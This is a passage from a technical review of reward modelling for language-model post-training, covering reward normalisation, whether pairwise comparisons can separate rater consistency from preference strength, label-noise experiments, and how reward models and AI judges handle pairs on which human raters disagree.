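Some developers leave out the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) mentions Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group mean. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) argues against the division because standardising turns rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 into the same values as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than standardising. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommender systems, instead divides by the spread of the whole training batch, so that gaps no larger than the estimation noise stay small.

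Both alternatives bring back the unequal scales. A compromise is to standardise within each dataset. The table compares the three kinds of division for a batch of four prompts with two responses each, after subtracting each prompt's mean. The careful crowd labelled the programming dataset, and the hurried crowd labelled the medical one.

| Prompt | Rewards | Divided by the prompt's spread | Divided by the batch's spread | Divided by the dataset's spread |
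|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, clear preference | 0 and 2 | ±1 | ±1.94 | ±1.41 |
| Programming, near tie | 0 and 0.02 | ±1 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 |
| Medical, clear preference | 0 and 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.49 | ±1.41 |
| Medical, near tie | 0 and 0.02 | ±1 | ±0.02 | ±0.06 |

Dividing by the dataset's spread gives the two clear preferences equal weight and keeps the near ties small. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use this step in *ReCal* to train a policy that decides which language model should answer a question. They first standardise rewards within each prompt, then multiply by the prompt's spread relative to the batch average, and finally standardise within each dataset. If there is only one kind of reward and the multiplier stays within its preset limits, the second step undoes the first step's division. So their method restores the gap sizes that GRPO discards and removes only the differences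 between datasets.

Their system answered 48.1% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets, against 41.4% for an earlier router trained by reinforcement learning. The improvement reflects several changes at once, and the rewards came mostly from checking answers, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

For preference data, dividing by the dataset's spread works only if the raters within each dataset are similarly consistent and preferences are about equally strong across datasets. If people really care more about medical errors than about untidy code, the division removes that difference too. If one dataset mixes careful and hurried raters, the two groups' reward gaps stay on different scales.

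## Can comparisons separate consistency from preference strength?

Someone who wants gaps to match the vote, or who uses only the order of responses, doesn't need to know whether a small gap comes from weak preferences or careless raters. This information is necessary for gaps to show preference strength, because the correction divides each gap by the raters' consistency. It is also needed for models that predict a mean and a spread, if the spread is to have the same unit on every prompt. Whether choices contain this information is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on whether consistency varies between raters or between prompts.

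### What choices cannot show

Let s be the preference strength between two responses and q the noise scale on their prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/q)).

Now multiply the strength and the noise scale by the same positive number c:

(c × s) / (c × q) = s / q, so P(A over B) stays the same.

The number c can differ from one prompt to the next. In the earlier example, the gap of 0.5 on the medical prompts fits a strength of 1 with a noise scale of 2 and a strength of 0.25 with a noise scale of 0.5 equally well. Even ten million more votes could not distinguish these explanations, because both give a win probability of 62.2%.

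Comparing more responses to the same prompt doesn't separate a rater's consistency from the strength of their preferences. Suppose a rater forms an impression of each response, equal to its true value plus q times a random error, and ranks the responses by impression. Multiplying every value and q by the same positive number changes no ranking. So no feedback that depends only on the order of responses to one prompt can reveal q, whether the rater picks the better of two, picks the best of five or ranks all ten. Choices do reveal the relative strength of preferences within a prompt. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 0.5, the first preference is twice as strong as the second, whatever q is. Comparisons between responses to different prompts could in principle put the prompts on a common scale, but they would also reflect raters' preferences between the requests themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues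 note that their method of ranking comparisons by strength has the same limit as Bradley–Terry, in that scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them.

Votes on three responses to the same prompt can reveal attention that varies between comparisons, but not attention that is equally low in all of them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. If raters give only half their attention to A against C, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and A over C are 1, 1 and 1. No set of scores fits these, because A's lead over C must equal the sum of the other two leads. If raters give half their attention to all three comparisons, the log-odds are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and scores with half the original gaps fit perfectly.

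Inattentive raters may also fall back on a habit, such as choosing the more concise answer. Suppose the longer answer is better by 1, inattention shrinks that gap to 0.3, and the habit adds 0.5 in favor of the shorter answer. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer are then −0.2, so the shorter answer wins 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit exactly, so the reward model learns it as quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and habit produce the same choices.

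### Consistency that differs between raters

Comparisons can separate consistency from preference strength, up to one common factor, when consistency is a property of the rater. If the careful and hurried crowds share the same preferences and label the same pairs, the ratio of their log-odds gives the ratio of their consistencies, as the earlier calculation showed. This ratio should be 4 on every pair because preference strength cancels.

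This model can also be tested against the data. Two crowds judging three pairs produce six log-odds, which the model describes with four free numbers (two consistencies and three strengths, minus one because their common scale is arbitrary). If the ratio of the crowds' log-odds is 4 on one pair and 1 on another, no two consistency factors can explain the votes, so the crowds don't have the same preference strengths. Crowds that label different pairs can still be compared through a third group that shares pairs with each.

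In practice, a developer needs votes on many shared pairs, because a single pair gives too noisy an estimate. With 100 votes from each crowd on a pair of strength 1, the standard errors of the log-odds are about 0.31 and 0.21, so the estimated ratio of 4 has a relative error of over 40%.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate consistency from the rater's characteristics instead of fitting a separate factor for each person. In their model,

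consistency = known part + weighted sum of the rater's characteristics,

and the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Without the known part, one could double all the weights in the consistency and halve all the weights in the reward, and no probability would change. A part with a fixed value can't double, so it removes this freedom. They describe it as essential for separating the two sets of weights.

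They applied the model to PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and built 42,306 comparisons from it. For the known part, they took the first characteristic in each rater's profile and gave it a weight of exactly 1. That number is a convention that sets the unit and the sign, and nothing in the votes supports it. The sign matters because their model allows negative consistency, and reversing the signs of both consistency and reward leaves every probability unchanged. If the first characteristic went with less reliable choices, the best-fitting rewards would have their signs reversed.

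In the fitted model, people aged 55 to 64 had a consistency 0.283 higher than the baseline group, people somewhat familiar with language models were 0.203 higher, and fluent English speakers were only 0.009 higher. The confidence intervals are very narrow (0.183 to 0.192 for ages 35 to 44), but they reflect only sampling error and assume that the model is right. Liu, Lu and Sun's model treats a rater's characteristics as independent of the prompts and responses, which is doubtful here because PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations. If older participants asked questions on which the answers differed more in quality, that alone would make their choices look more consistent.

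The model also doesn't let the noise scale depend on the prompt. Adding prompt features to the consistency formula would not by itself separate consistency from preference strength, because a neural reward model can learn larger or smaller gaps on any kind of prompt and so could absorb whatever the formula assigned to that prompt. Any separation would come from restrictions on the reward model, such as freezing its features in advance.

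### Carelessness or a firm split?

Everything above assumes that raters share the same preferences. If a crowd's members are careful but firmly divided 62 to 38, the log-odds are again 0.5, and a model with one factor per crowd will misclassify them as careless. Choices from anonymous raters do not settle whether a crowd is careless or divided. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably estimate, from anonymous labels, how much preference strength varies between people, however many labels there are. Most practical training uses such methods.

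The remedy only requires the developer to collect two choices from the same person and record that they belong together. The paper trains a model to predict the chance that one person picks the second response in both comparisons. The simplest case is asking the same question twice. If every rater chooses A with probability 75%, independently each time, about 56% choose A both times (0.75²). If three quarters of raters always choose A and the rest never do, 75% choose A both times. The difference of 19 percentage points equals the variance between people in the chance of choosing A in the second group.

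Rankings of several responses can reveal differences between raters that pairwise votes miss. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is split 50 to 50, exactly as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. But B is in the middle of every ranking in the first population and only a third of the rankings in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the different preferences in a mixed group. Rankings don't help identify a prompt's noise scale, however, because rescaling the impressions changes neither whole rankings nor single choices.

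An evenly split vote can also come from people who have no preference but must choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how far pairwise data can distinguish lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by forced choices. A "no preference" option would record some of that indifference directly, and indifferent people should also sometimes change their answers when asked again.

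### Known margins and the HelpSteer audits

To find a prompt's noise scale, a developer needs something measured in fixed units that do not stretch along with the strengths. Khorasani and colleagues, whose training method an earlier section described, prove when margins can do this. They start from the quantity inside their second loss, which they call the comparison score:

comparison score = (gap − margin) / q.

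Each prompt has one unknown q, and the margins are known numbers. The theorem is that the comparison scores determine q and every compared gap if and only if the margins cannot be written as

margin = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response),

with a single number h for each response.

Their illustration uses three responses, and numbers make it easier to follow. Let A be worth 3, B worth 2 and C worth 0, with q = 2 and a margin of 1 on every comparison. The comparison scores are 0 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The first two gaps must add up to the third, so adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves only the margins:

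0 + 0.5 − 1 = −(1 + 1 − 1) / q, which gives q = 2.

Multiplying each score by 2 and adding the margin recovers the gaps of 1, 2 and 3.

If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the scores become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and both sides of the equation are zero. These scores fit both a noise scale of 2 with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and a noise scale of 4 with gaps of 1, 3 and 4.

The second set of margins is what a perfectly coherent rater would give. If A is one step better than B, and B is one step better than C, then A should be two steps better than C. This method can find q only from margins that don't add up, so it fails when labels measure strength perfectly in equal steps. If the margins nearly add up, small errors in the scores produce large errors in q.

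Khorasani and colleagues checked how often the public data they trained on meet the condition, excluding ties and one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Prompts with one pair of responses | Prompts meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 6,766 | 6,765 | 6,764 | 0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 36,299 | 22,756 | 22,112 | 12 |

A single pair with one label can never meet the condition. Twelve prompts in HelpSteer3 do, 11 because the same pair appears with two different strength labels and one because it has a closed loop of different responses. These counts use the combined labels from training. Treating each rater's vote separately would probably add many prompts, since raters often give the same pair different grades. But the problem would remain, because the theorem assumes the comparison scores are known. A rater's label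 is not a comparison score, and estimating the score from how often people choose each response brings back the ambiguity between consistency and preference strength.

This is why Khorasani and colleagues fit a single network to the scales of all prompts, but one of their own examples shows that this pooling guarantees little. In the example, two prompts each have one comparison whose gap exceeds its margin by 0.55, and the two scales must multiply to 1. Equal scales are not a local minimum of the fitting loss. With the penalty and limits they use, the loss is lowest when one scale is 2 and the other 0.5, although the prompts have identical data. They also construct a case in which a prompt gets a larger scale only because its responses vary more in length.

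### What "much better" means to a rater

Strength labels can separate consistency from preference strength if raters compare their impressions with a fixed standard. For example, raters in the three groups that gave response A 75% of the vote might say "much better" when one response seems more than 2 units better than the other.

| Raters | Choose A | Same person chooses A twice | Call A much better | Call B much better |
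|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, mild preference | 75% | 56% | 5% | 1% |
| Careless, strong preference | 75% | 56% | 52% | 11% |
| Firmly split over values | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The repeated question identifies the third group, and the grades separate the first two. But a rater may instead use "much better" to mean "so much better that I can't have got it wrong". The standard for "much better" then rises with the rater's noise. If that standard is twice the noise scale, 29% of both the careful and the careless group call A much better, and the grades give no more information about noise than the choices did. The two losses that Khorasani and colleagues compare correspond to these two meanings. A full model of the grades has the same problem, because cut-offs that can vary freely from prompt to prompt will offset any change in noise.

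Khorasani and colleagues tested how often a rater in HelpSteer3 agrees with the others who judged the same pair. They held out one rater's judgment and kept the pair only if at least two others remained and all of them preferred the same response. When the others' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, where 1 means "slightly better", the held-out rater agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. The held-out rater agreed in all 1,864 cases where the average was between 1.5 and 2.5, and in all 2,065 cases where it was 2.5 or more.

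Strong labels therefore go with more repeatable choices. People may have stronger preferences on those pairs, or the noise there may be lower. Khorasani and colleagues say the test cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures neither the true gap nor the true noise scale.

The perfect agreement may also be partly a result of filtering. HelpSteer2's filter allowed a spread of at most two grades. If HelpSteer3 used a similar filter, a pair on which two raters said "better" (+2) and a third said the other response was slightly better (−1) would have been removed. Dissent could then survive only where both other raters had said "slightly better". The counts are consistent with this, since only about 118 of the 7,165 judgments disagreed, all in the weakest category, and they came from about 5% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement in HelpSteer2's unfiltered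 judgments.

### Anchor labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds a fixed standard to a mean-and-spread model. Each of its two quality labels per response, which it calls anchors, records whether the response's value exceeds a threshold, for instance one for "acceptable" and a higher one for "good". Let z1 and z2 be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of yes answers. Then

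spread = (higher threshold − lower threshold) / (z1 − z2)

mean = lower threshold + spread × z1.

With thresholds at 0 and 2, suppose 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it good. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 2. If 84% call it acceptable but only 0.1% call it good, z2 is −3, and both the spread and the mean are 0.5. With only the "acceptable" threshold, these two responses would look the same. The thresholds work poorly if they are very close together or so extreme that nearly everyone gives the same answer.

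The proof assumes that the anchors and the choices come from the same underlying values. In the experiments, however, the anchors came from an existing reward model or an AI judge. That model scored each response, and the thresholds were set at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The unit therefore comes from the outside model, and each response gets one fixed pair of answers, however much human raters would have disagreed. A spread learned from these labels partly reflects how predictable the outside model's scores are, so it is weak evidence about the raters' noise.

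With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the same mean-and-spread model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. Good labels from a capable judge would probably help any reward model, and the main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model that also received them. So the gains are not evidence that the method separated strength from noise, although it did recover both in a simulation with known values.

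### Data that would decide the question

A developer could test whether comparisons separate consistency from preference strength in a particular pool of data by using a few hundred prompts drawn from every dataset, as long as each label identifies its rater.

All the crowds would label the same prompts. On pairs with a preference strength of 2, about 500 votes from the hurried crowd and 350 from the careful one would give each crowd's log-odds with a standard error of about 10%. Much easier pairs are less useful, because the careful crowd would almost never make mistakes on them. Each prompt would have at least three responses, compared in every combination, to show whether raters' attention varies among pairs from the same prompt. Raters would see some pairs again after a few days, to separate lasting disagreements between raters from occasional mistakes.

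The same people would also judge each response against two standards that mean the same thing on every prompt. "Good" is a poor standard, because a good limerick and a good dosage instruction have little in common. A more promising measure is how long the rater would wait to get the better response instead of the worse one, since a minute is the same length on every prompt. This would make one person's preferences comparable across prompts, but not comparable with other people's.

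The developer would still need to test the method, most cleanly by changing the noise on purpose. Half the raters, chosen at random, could judge the pairs under a short time limit. Their preferences should match the other half's, so a sound method would estimate a larger noise scale for them but the same preference strengths. If the estimated strengths shrank as well, the method would not be separating noise from preference strength, and the developer should not use it to correct the gaps. The time limit might also push raters towards habits such as choosing the shorter answer, so some pairs should have responses of equal length.

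A method that passed this test could then estimate preference strengths for the programming and medical prompts. If the medical strengths equalled the programming ones, the fourfold difference in gaps would come from hurried labelling, and the correction would be justified. If they were still a quarter as large, the raters would care less about the quality of the medical answers they saw, and dividing by an assumed consistency would introduce an error that the pooled model didn't have.

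## Do reward models shrink their gaps where raters disagree?

We often can't tell from choices alone why raters split on a pair, but pooling their choices should shrink the reward gap whatever the cause, from 2.94 when 95% of raters agree to 0.41 when 60% do. Anyone with a trained reward model and several votes on each test pair can check whether its gaps follow this pattern.

### Gaps on agreed and divided pairs

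Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The 189 MultiPref raters compared two responses directly. For the roughly 1,000 HelpSteer2 raters, Zhang and colleagues used the difference between a rater's 1-to-5 scores for the two responses as that rater's preference. They counted a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as clear, and sorted the pairs into four kinds:

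- Agreed preferences, where no rater rejected the majority's choice.
- Agreed ties, where most raters called the responses equal.
- Divided pairs, where raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had a clear preference.
- Sharply divided pairs, the subset of divided pairs where each response had raters who clearly preferred it. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

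They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for each dataset, one version on the majority choice for each pair and another on every vote as a separate label. For HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict a response's 1-to-5 score directly. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset and measured the absolute difference between the two responses' rewards, regardless of which response raters preferred.

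The regression model trained on majority labels had an average gap of 1.57 points between its higher- and lower-scored responses on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on sharply divided pairs. Compared with agreed preferences, the gap was 45% smaller where raters agreed the responses were about equal, but only 15% smaller where they clearly preferred different responses. A model that predicted the average opinion would usually give sharply divided pairs small gaps, because the raters' opposing scores partly cancel.

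Zhang and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry models also had similar reward gaps on divided pairs and on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every vote. For the other two kinds of pair, the table gives the average win probability these models assigned to the response they scored higher, where 50% would be a tie.

| Dataset | Labels used in training | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
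|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority choice | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref | Every vote | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority choice | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2 | Every vote | 72% | 63% |

Training on every vote shrank the gaps where raters disagreed, but it also shrank them where raters agreed. In MultiPref, the average for agreed preferences corresponds to a gap of about 1.32 with majority labels and 0.71 with every vote. For agreed ties, the gap fell from about 0.66 to 0.32. On HelpSteer2, the regression model's gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 for agreed preferences and from 0.86 to 0.34 for agreed ties. All of these gaps fell by roughly half, much as they would if all the scores were divided by a constant.

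Two larger published reward models did no better. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the response it preferred an average of 84% on agreed preferences in MultiPref and still gave it 76% on agreed ties. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had a reward gap of 7.33, in its own units, on agreed preferences and roughly half that, 3.48, on agreed ties, but Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about it on divided pairs.

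### Using the gap to find divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether developers could use a small gap as a warning that people disagree about a pair. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with sharp disagreement has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5.

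| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, every vote | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded votes | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share of raters giving each score | – | 0.648 |

The top four rows use only the size of the gap, and all of them fall slightly below chance. With 500 test pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 are sharply divided, the standard error is around 0.04 or a little more. The scores are therefore consistent with chance and don't support the prediction that gaps are smaller on divided pairs. If the high-agreement group includes pairs that raters agree are tied, a method that looks for small gaps will flag those pairs before the divided ones, which could partly explain why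 the scores are below 0.5.

The models in the last three rows predict a range of scores for each response, which gives the developer something besides the gap to work with. For the mean-and-spread models, Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by

|μA − μB| − w × (σA + σB),

where lower values are more suspicious and they tuned the weight w on 500 development pairs. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 1, but the responses in one have spreads of 0.5 and those in the other have spreads of 2. With w = 0.5, the first pair scores 0.5 and the second scores −1, so the second looks more divisive.

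An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. If 11% of pairs are sharply divided, and the suspicion scores of divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, removing the most suspicious 10% of pairs would discard about four agreed pairs for every divided one. It would also miss more than four fifths of the divided pairs.

Predicting disagreement is difficult partly because a few raters cannot reliably show which pairs divide people. Suppose 95% of raters would choose the same response on half of all pairs, and 65% would on the other half. Four raters would split on 19% of the first kind and agree unanimously on 19% of the second. Even a model that gave the exact share of all raters who would choose each response would have an AUROC of only 0.81 at predicting which pairs split the four raters. If the shares were 85% and 70%, its AUROC would be 0.64. The distributional models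 may therefore be closer to the achievable limit than they look, but the Bradley–Terry models are well below it in both examples.

### Why the calculation and the measurements differ

The pooling calculation assumes that the reward model can learn a separate gap for each pair. A network has to predict the vote on new pairs from the text, so it can shrink its gaps on divided pairs only if something in the text distinguishes them from agreed ones. Suppose that 95% of raters choose the same response on three quarters of the pairs, and 60% do on the rest. If the text gives no clue about which pairs are which, the best single prediction is

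0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 60% = 86%,

a gap of 1.84 for every pair. The correct gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. This model would pass a calibration check, because its favourite does win 86% of the votes overall. So the close match between gaps and win rates that Bai and colleagues found on their helpfulness data does not show that gaps are right on divided prompts.

The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified, such as a difference in length, are often visible in the text, but they also appear in many pairs on which raters agree. Khorasani and colleagues ran into the same problem when their network's predictions of rater spread barely correlated with the actual spread on new prompts.

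Agreed ties are probably easier because the two responses are often alike, and a network tends to give similar texts similar scores. Padmakumar and colleagues list paraphrases and prompts with several correct answers as separate reasons why users choose differently. Two paraphrases will get a small gap almost automatically, but two different answers to an open question might get any gap, so the network must learn from the votes that it should be small.

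Label processing removes some of the votes from which a reward model could learn to shrink its gaps where raters disagree. Both large published models were trained on the public version of HelpSteer2, which leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. Majority labels remove further dissent, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on every vote were no better at identifying pairs that divided raters.

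Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, and a large network can fit that vote with a large reward gap even if other raters would have split almost evenly. The size of the gap depends partly on how much the votes on similar prompts constrain the network.

### Random label errors do shrink gaps

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested a simpler form of inconsistency by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the labels. They used four public datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

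If a response wins a share P of the votes and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, its share becomes

0.7 × P + 0.3 × (1 − P) = 0.3 + 0.4 × P.

Flipping 30% of labels at random lowers a 95% win rate to 68% and shrinks its reward gap from 2.94 to 0.75. A 75% win rate falls to 60%, and its gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.41. Trained models showed the same trend. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted win probabilities moved closer to 50% for every dataset and model size.

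The pooling calculation therefore gets the general direction right when errors are random and equally common everywhere. The network doesn't have to detect which pairs are affected, because the same correction applies to all of them. Shen and colleagues flipped labels at one rate throughout each dataset, so their experiment does not show whether a model would shrink its gaps only on medical prompts if only the medical raters were careless. Doing so should be easier than detecting individual pairs on which raters disagree, since the subject of a prompt is clear from its text.

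They describe reward models as extremely robust to these errors, because accuracy changed little until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. The lowest, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's data, kept 79%. The models are less robust than these percentages suggest, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

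Flipping labels even improved calibration. Shen and colleagues grouped the predictions by size and compared each group's average win probability with how often the predicted winner actually won. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from an AI judge, the average difference fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping pulls predictions towards 50%, so the improvement implies that the original model was overconfident. Shrinking all the gaps after training is a simpler way to correct overconfidence than adding label noise, and it doesn't damage the order of the responses.

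The experiment also gives direct evidence that the scale of the gaps depends on the training data. Shen and colleagues trained a separate version of the 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using equal numbers of examples, and tested all the versions on RewardBench. With no labels flipped, some datasets produced noticeably more confident predictions than others. This doesn't show how the scales would combine in one model trained on the pooled data, but it does mean that raw gaps from the four models are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

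Predictions for the models trained on Anthropic's data and on votes from the Chatbot Arena website moved towards 50% fastest as errors increased. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have contained more errors to begin with. But they also found that the two responses in Anthropic's pairs are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. Weak preferences between similar responses would also make predictions less confident, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

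### Does consistency vary by rater or by subject?

A developer could deal with inconsistent ratings by finding the unreliable raters if the inconsistency came mainly from individuals. But if it varied with the subject, a pooled reward model could learn smaller gaps on some subjects even when every rater labelled all of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined this question using PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100, and PRISM, in which participants scored the responses in their own conversations.

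The first step was to find cases where one person had scored similar material at least 15 points apart. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The overall rate in PRISM is unclear, because the main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%).

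To compare people with subjects, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random prompts scored by the same rater.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme were no more alike than scores for unrelated prompts. A statistical model fitted to 2,216 ratios from 97 raters split the variance into 0.036 between themes, 0.008 between raters, and 0.026 unexplained. Themes therefore accounted for about half of the variance and individual raters for about a ninth.

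The comparison suggests that the subject matters more than the rater, but the ratio is a doubtful measure of carelessness. A careful rater who scores five prompts in a theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from mild to severe will have a high ratio. Some themes may contain a wider range of prompts than others, which would produce a large variance between themes even if nobody made mistakes. The identical and reworded prompts are better evidence of inconsistency, but there were too few of them to compare subjects.

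Age, education, income and political views explained almost none of the differences between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report a similar pattern in PRISM. In the same dataset, however, Liu, Lu and Sun used a Bradley–Terry model and estimated much higher consistency for participants aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group. Ghafouri and colleagues measured the spread of each person's scores, while Liu, Lu and Sun measured how well each person's choices fit a shared reward.

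### Removing or reweighting inconsistent raters

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Raters' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency. If that is right, pooling does more than shrink the gaps, since extra votes from inconsistent raters would also move the average towards leniency. But part of the correlation may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything in a theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, and will look consistent because they are strict.

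Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

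Some prompts divide people almost evenly, so removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts. Without a comparison to removing a random half, the 18.6% can't be attributed entirely to inconsistency. The raters also judged prompts rather than choosing between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters improves a reward model.

Weighting is more promising when many raters judge the same pairs and somebody can check the answers. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the choices of 38 to 174 AI judges and reward models on each of four benchmarks where one response is known to be better. The weight of each judge was

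log( (correct choices + 1) / (wrong choices + 1) ),

counted on pairs set aside for this purpose. A judge who was right on 90 pairs out of 100 gets a weight of 2.11, and one who was right on 50 gets 0. A judge who was right on only 30 gets −0.83, so the method reverses that judge's choices. Li then adjusted the combined probabilities to match the known answers and tested them on other pairs.

Keeping only the most accurate judges could improve the raw predictions. After the adjustment, however, the full panel had a lower average loss than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks (0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2, for example). Li explains that disagreement from weak judges helps identify difficult pairs. This result supports keeping dissenting votes when a developer wants the size of a gap to reflect uncertainty.

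The result doesn't extend easily to human raters who differ over taste or values. Their questions have no correct answer, and counting departures from the majority choice as mistakes would again penalise considered dissent. These benchmarks also contained little lasting uncertainty, since an average loss of 0.006 corresponds to a probability of about 99.4% on the right response. Human raters also supply less data. A HelpSteer2 rater labelled about 75 examples on average. If that rater matched the majority on three quarters of them, the match rate would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so smaller differences between raters would be hard to detect.

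### AI judges on divided pairs

An AI judge can show that a pair is close by calling it a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave the same groups of pairs to a judge using Chatbot Arena's standard instructions and recorded how often it named a winner.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Sharply divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

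The judge was less decisive where human raters saw little difference, but on sharply divided pairs it named a winner at least as often as on agreed preferences. It showed the expected caution only on HelpSteer2's divided pairs, where it named a winner about 7 points less often, and this drop disappeared on the sharply divided ones. The reward models behaved similarly, reducing their gaps more on ties than on splits.

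The judge also tended to favour the same kinds of response. In divided MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%, with the rest tied. When both responses refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons and lost 12%. Refusals that prescribed a solution won 74%, and those that criticised the user's request or values won 65%. Refusals that plainly stated that the assistant couldn't comply lost 71%.

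Ambiguous requests produced a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that an assistant should not simply fulfil. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. Both policies are reasonable, but a model whose developer chose clarifying questions would score lower.

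The researchers tested whether this affects WildBench, an existing benchmark of real user requests. To find divisive prompts, they used the model that predicts the share of raters giving each score, averaged its predictions over responses from five leading assistants, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some assistants had complied and others had refused, and in 8 the request was underspecified. A random sample of 50 prompts would be needed for comparison to show how much the ranking helped. WildBench's AI judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases with a refusal. Among the underspecified prompts, an assistant asked for clarification in six cases, and the judge preferred another response in five of them.

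## What happens when human and AI labels are merged

An AI judge picks a winner about as often on pairs that sharply divide people as on pairs where people agree, so its labels rarely show that people would disagree. Developers still pool AI labels with human ones, largely because AI labels are cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) estimates that a preference label from its annotators costs between $0.10 and $0.70, and that an AI label often costs 10 to 100 times less. Pooling creates two problems. AI labels usually have a different scale from human labels, and AI judges sometimes prefer different responses than people do. With the right data, a developer can correct the scale by arithmetic, but rescaling can't correct the difference in preferences.

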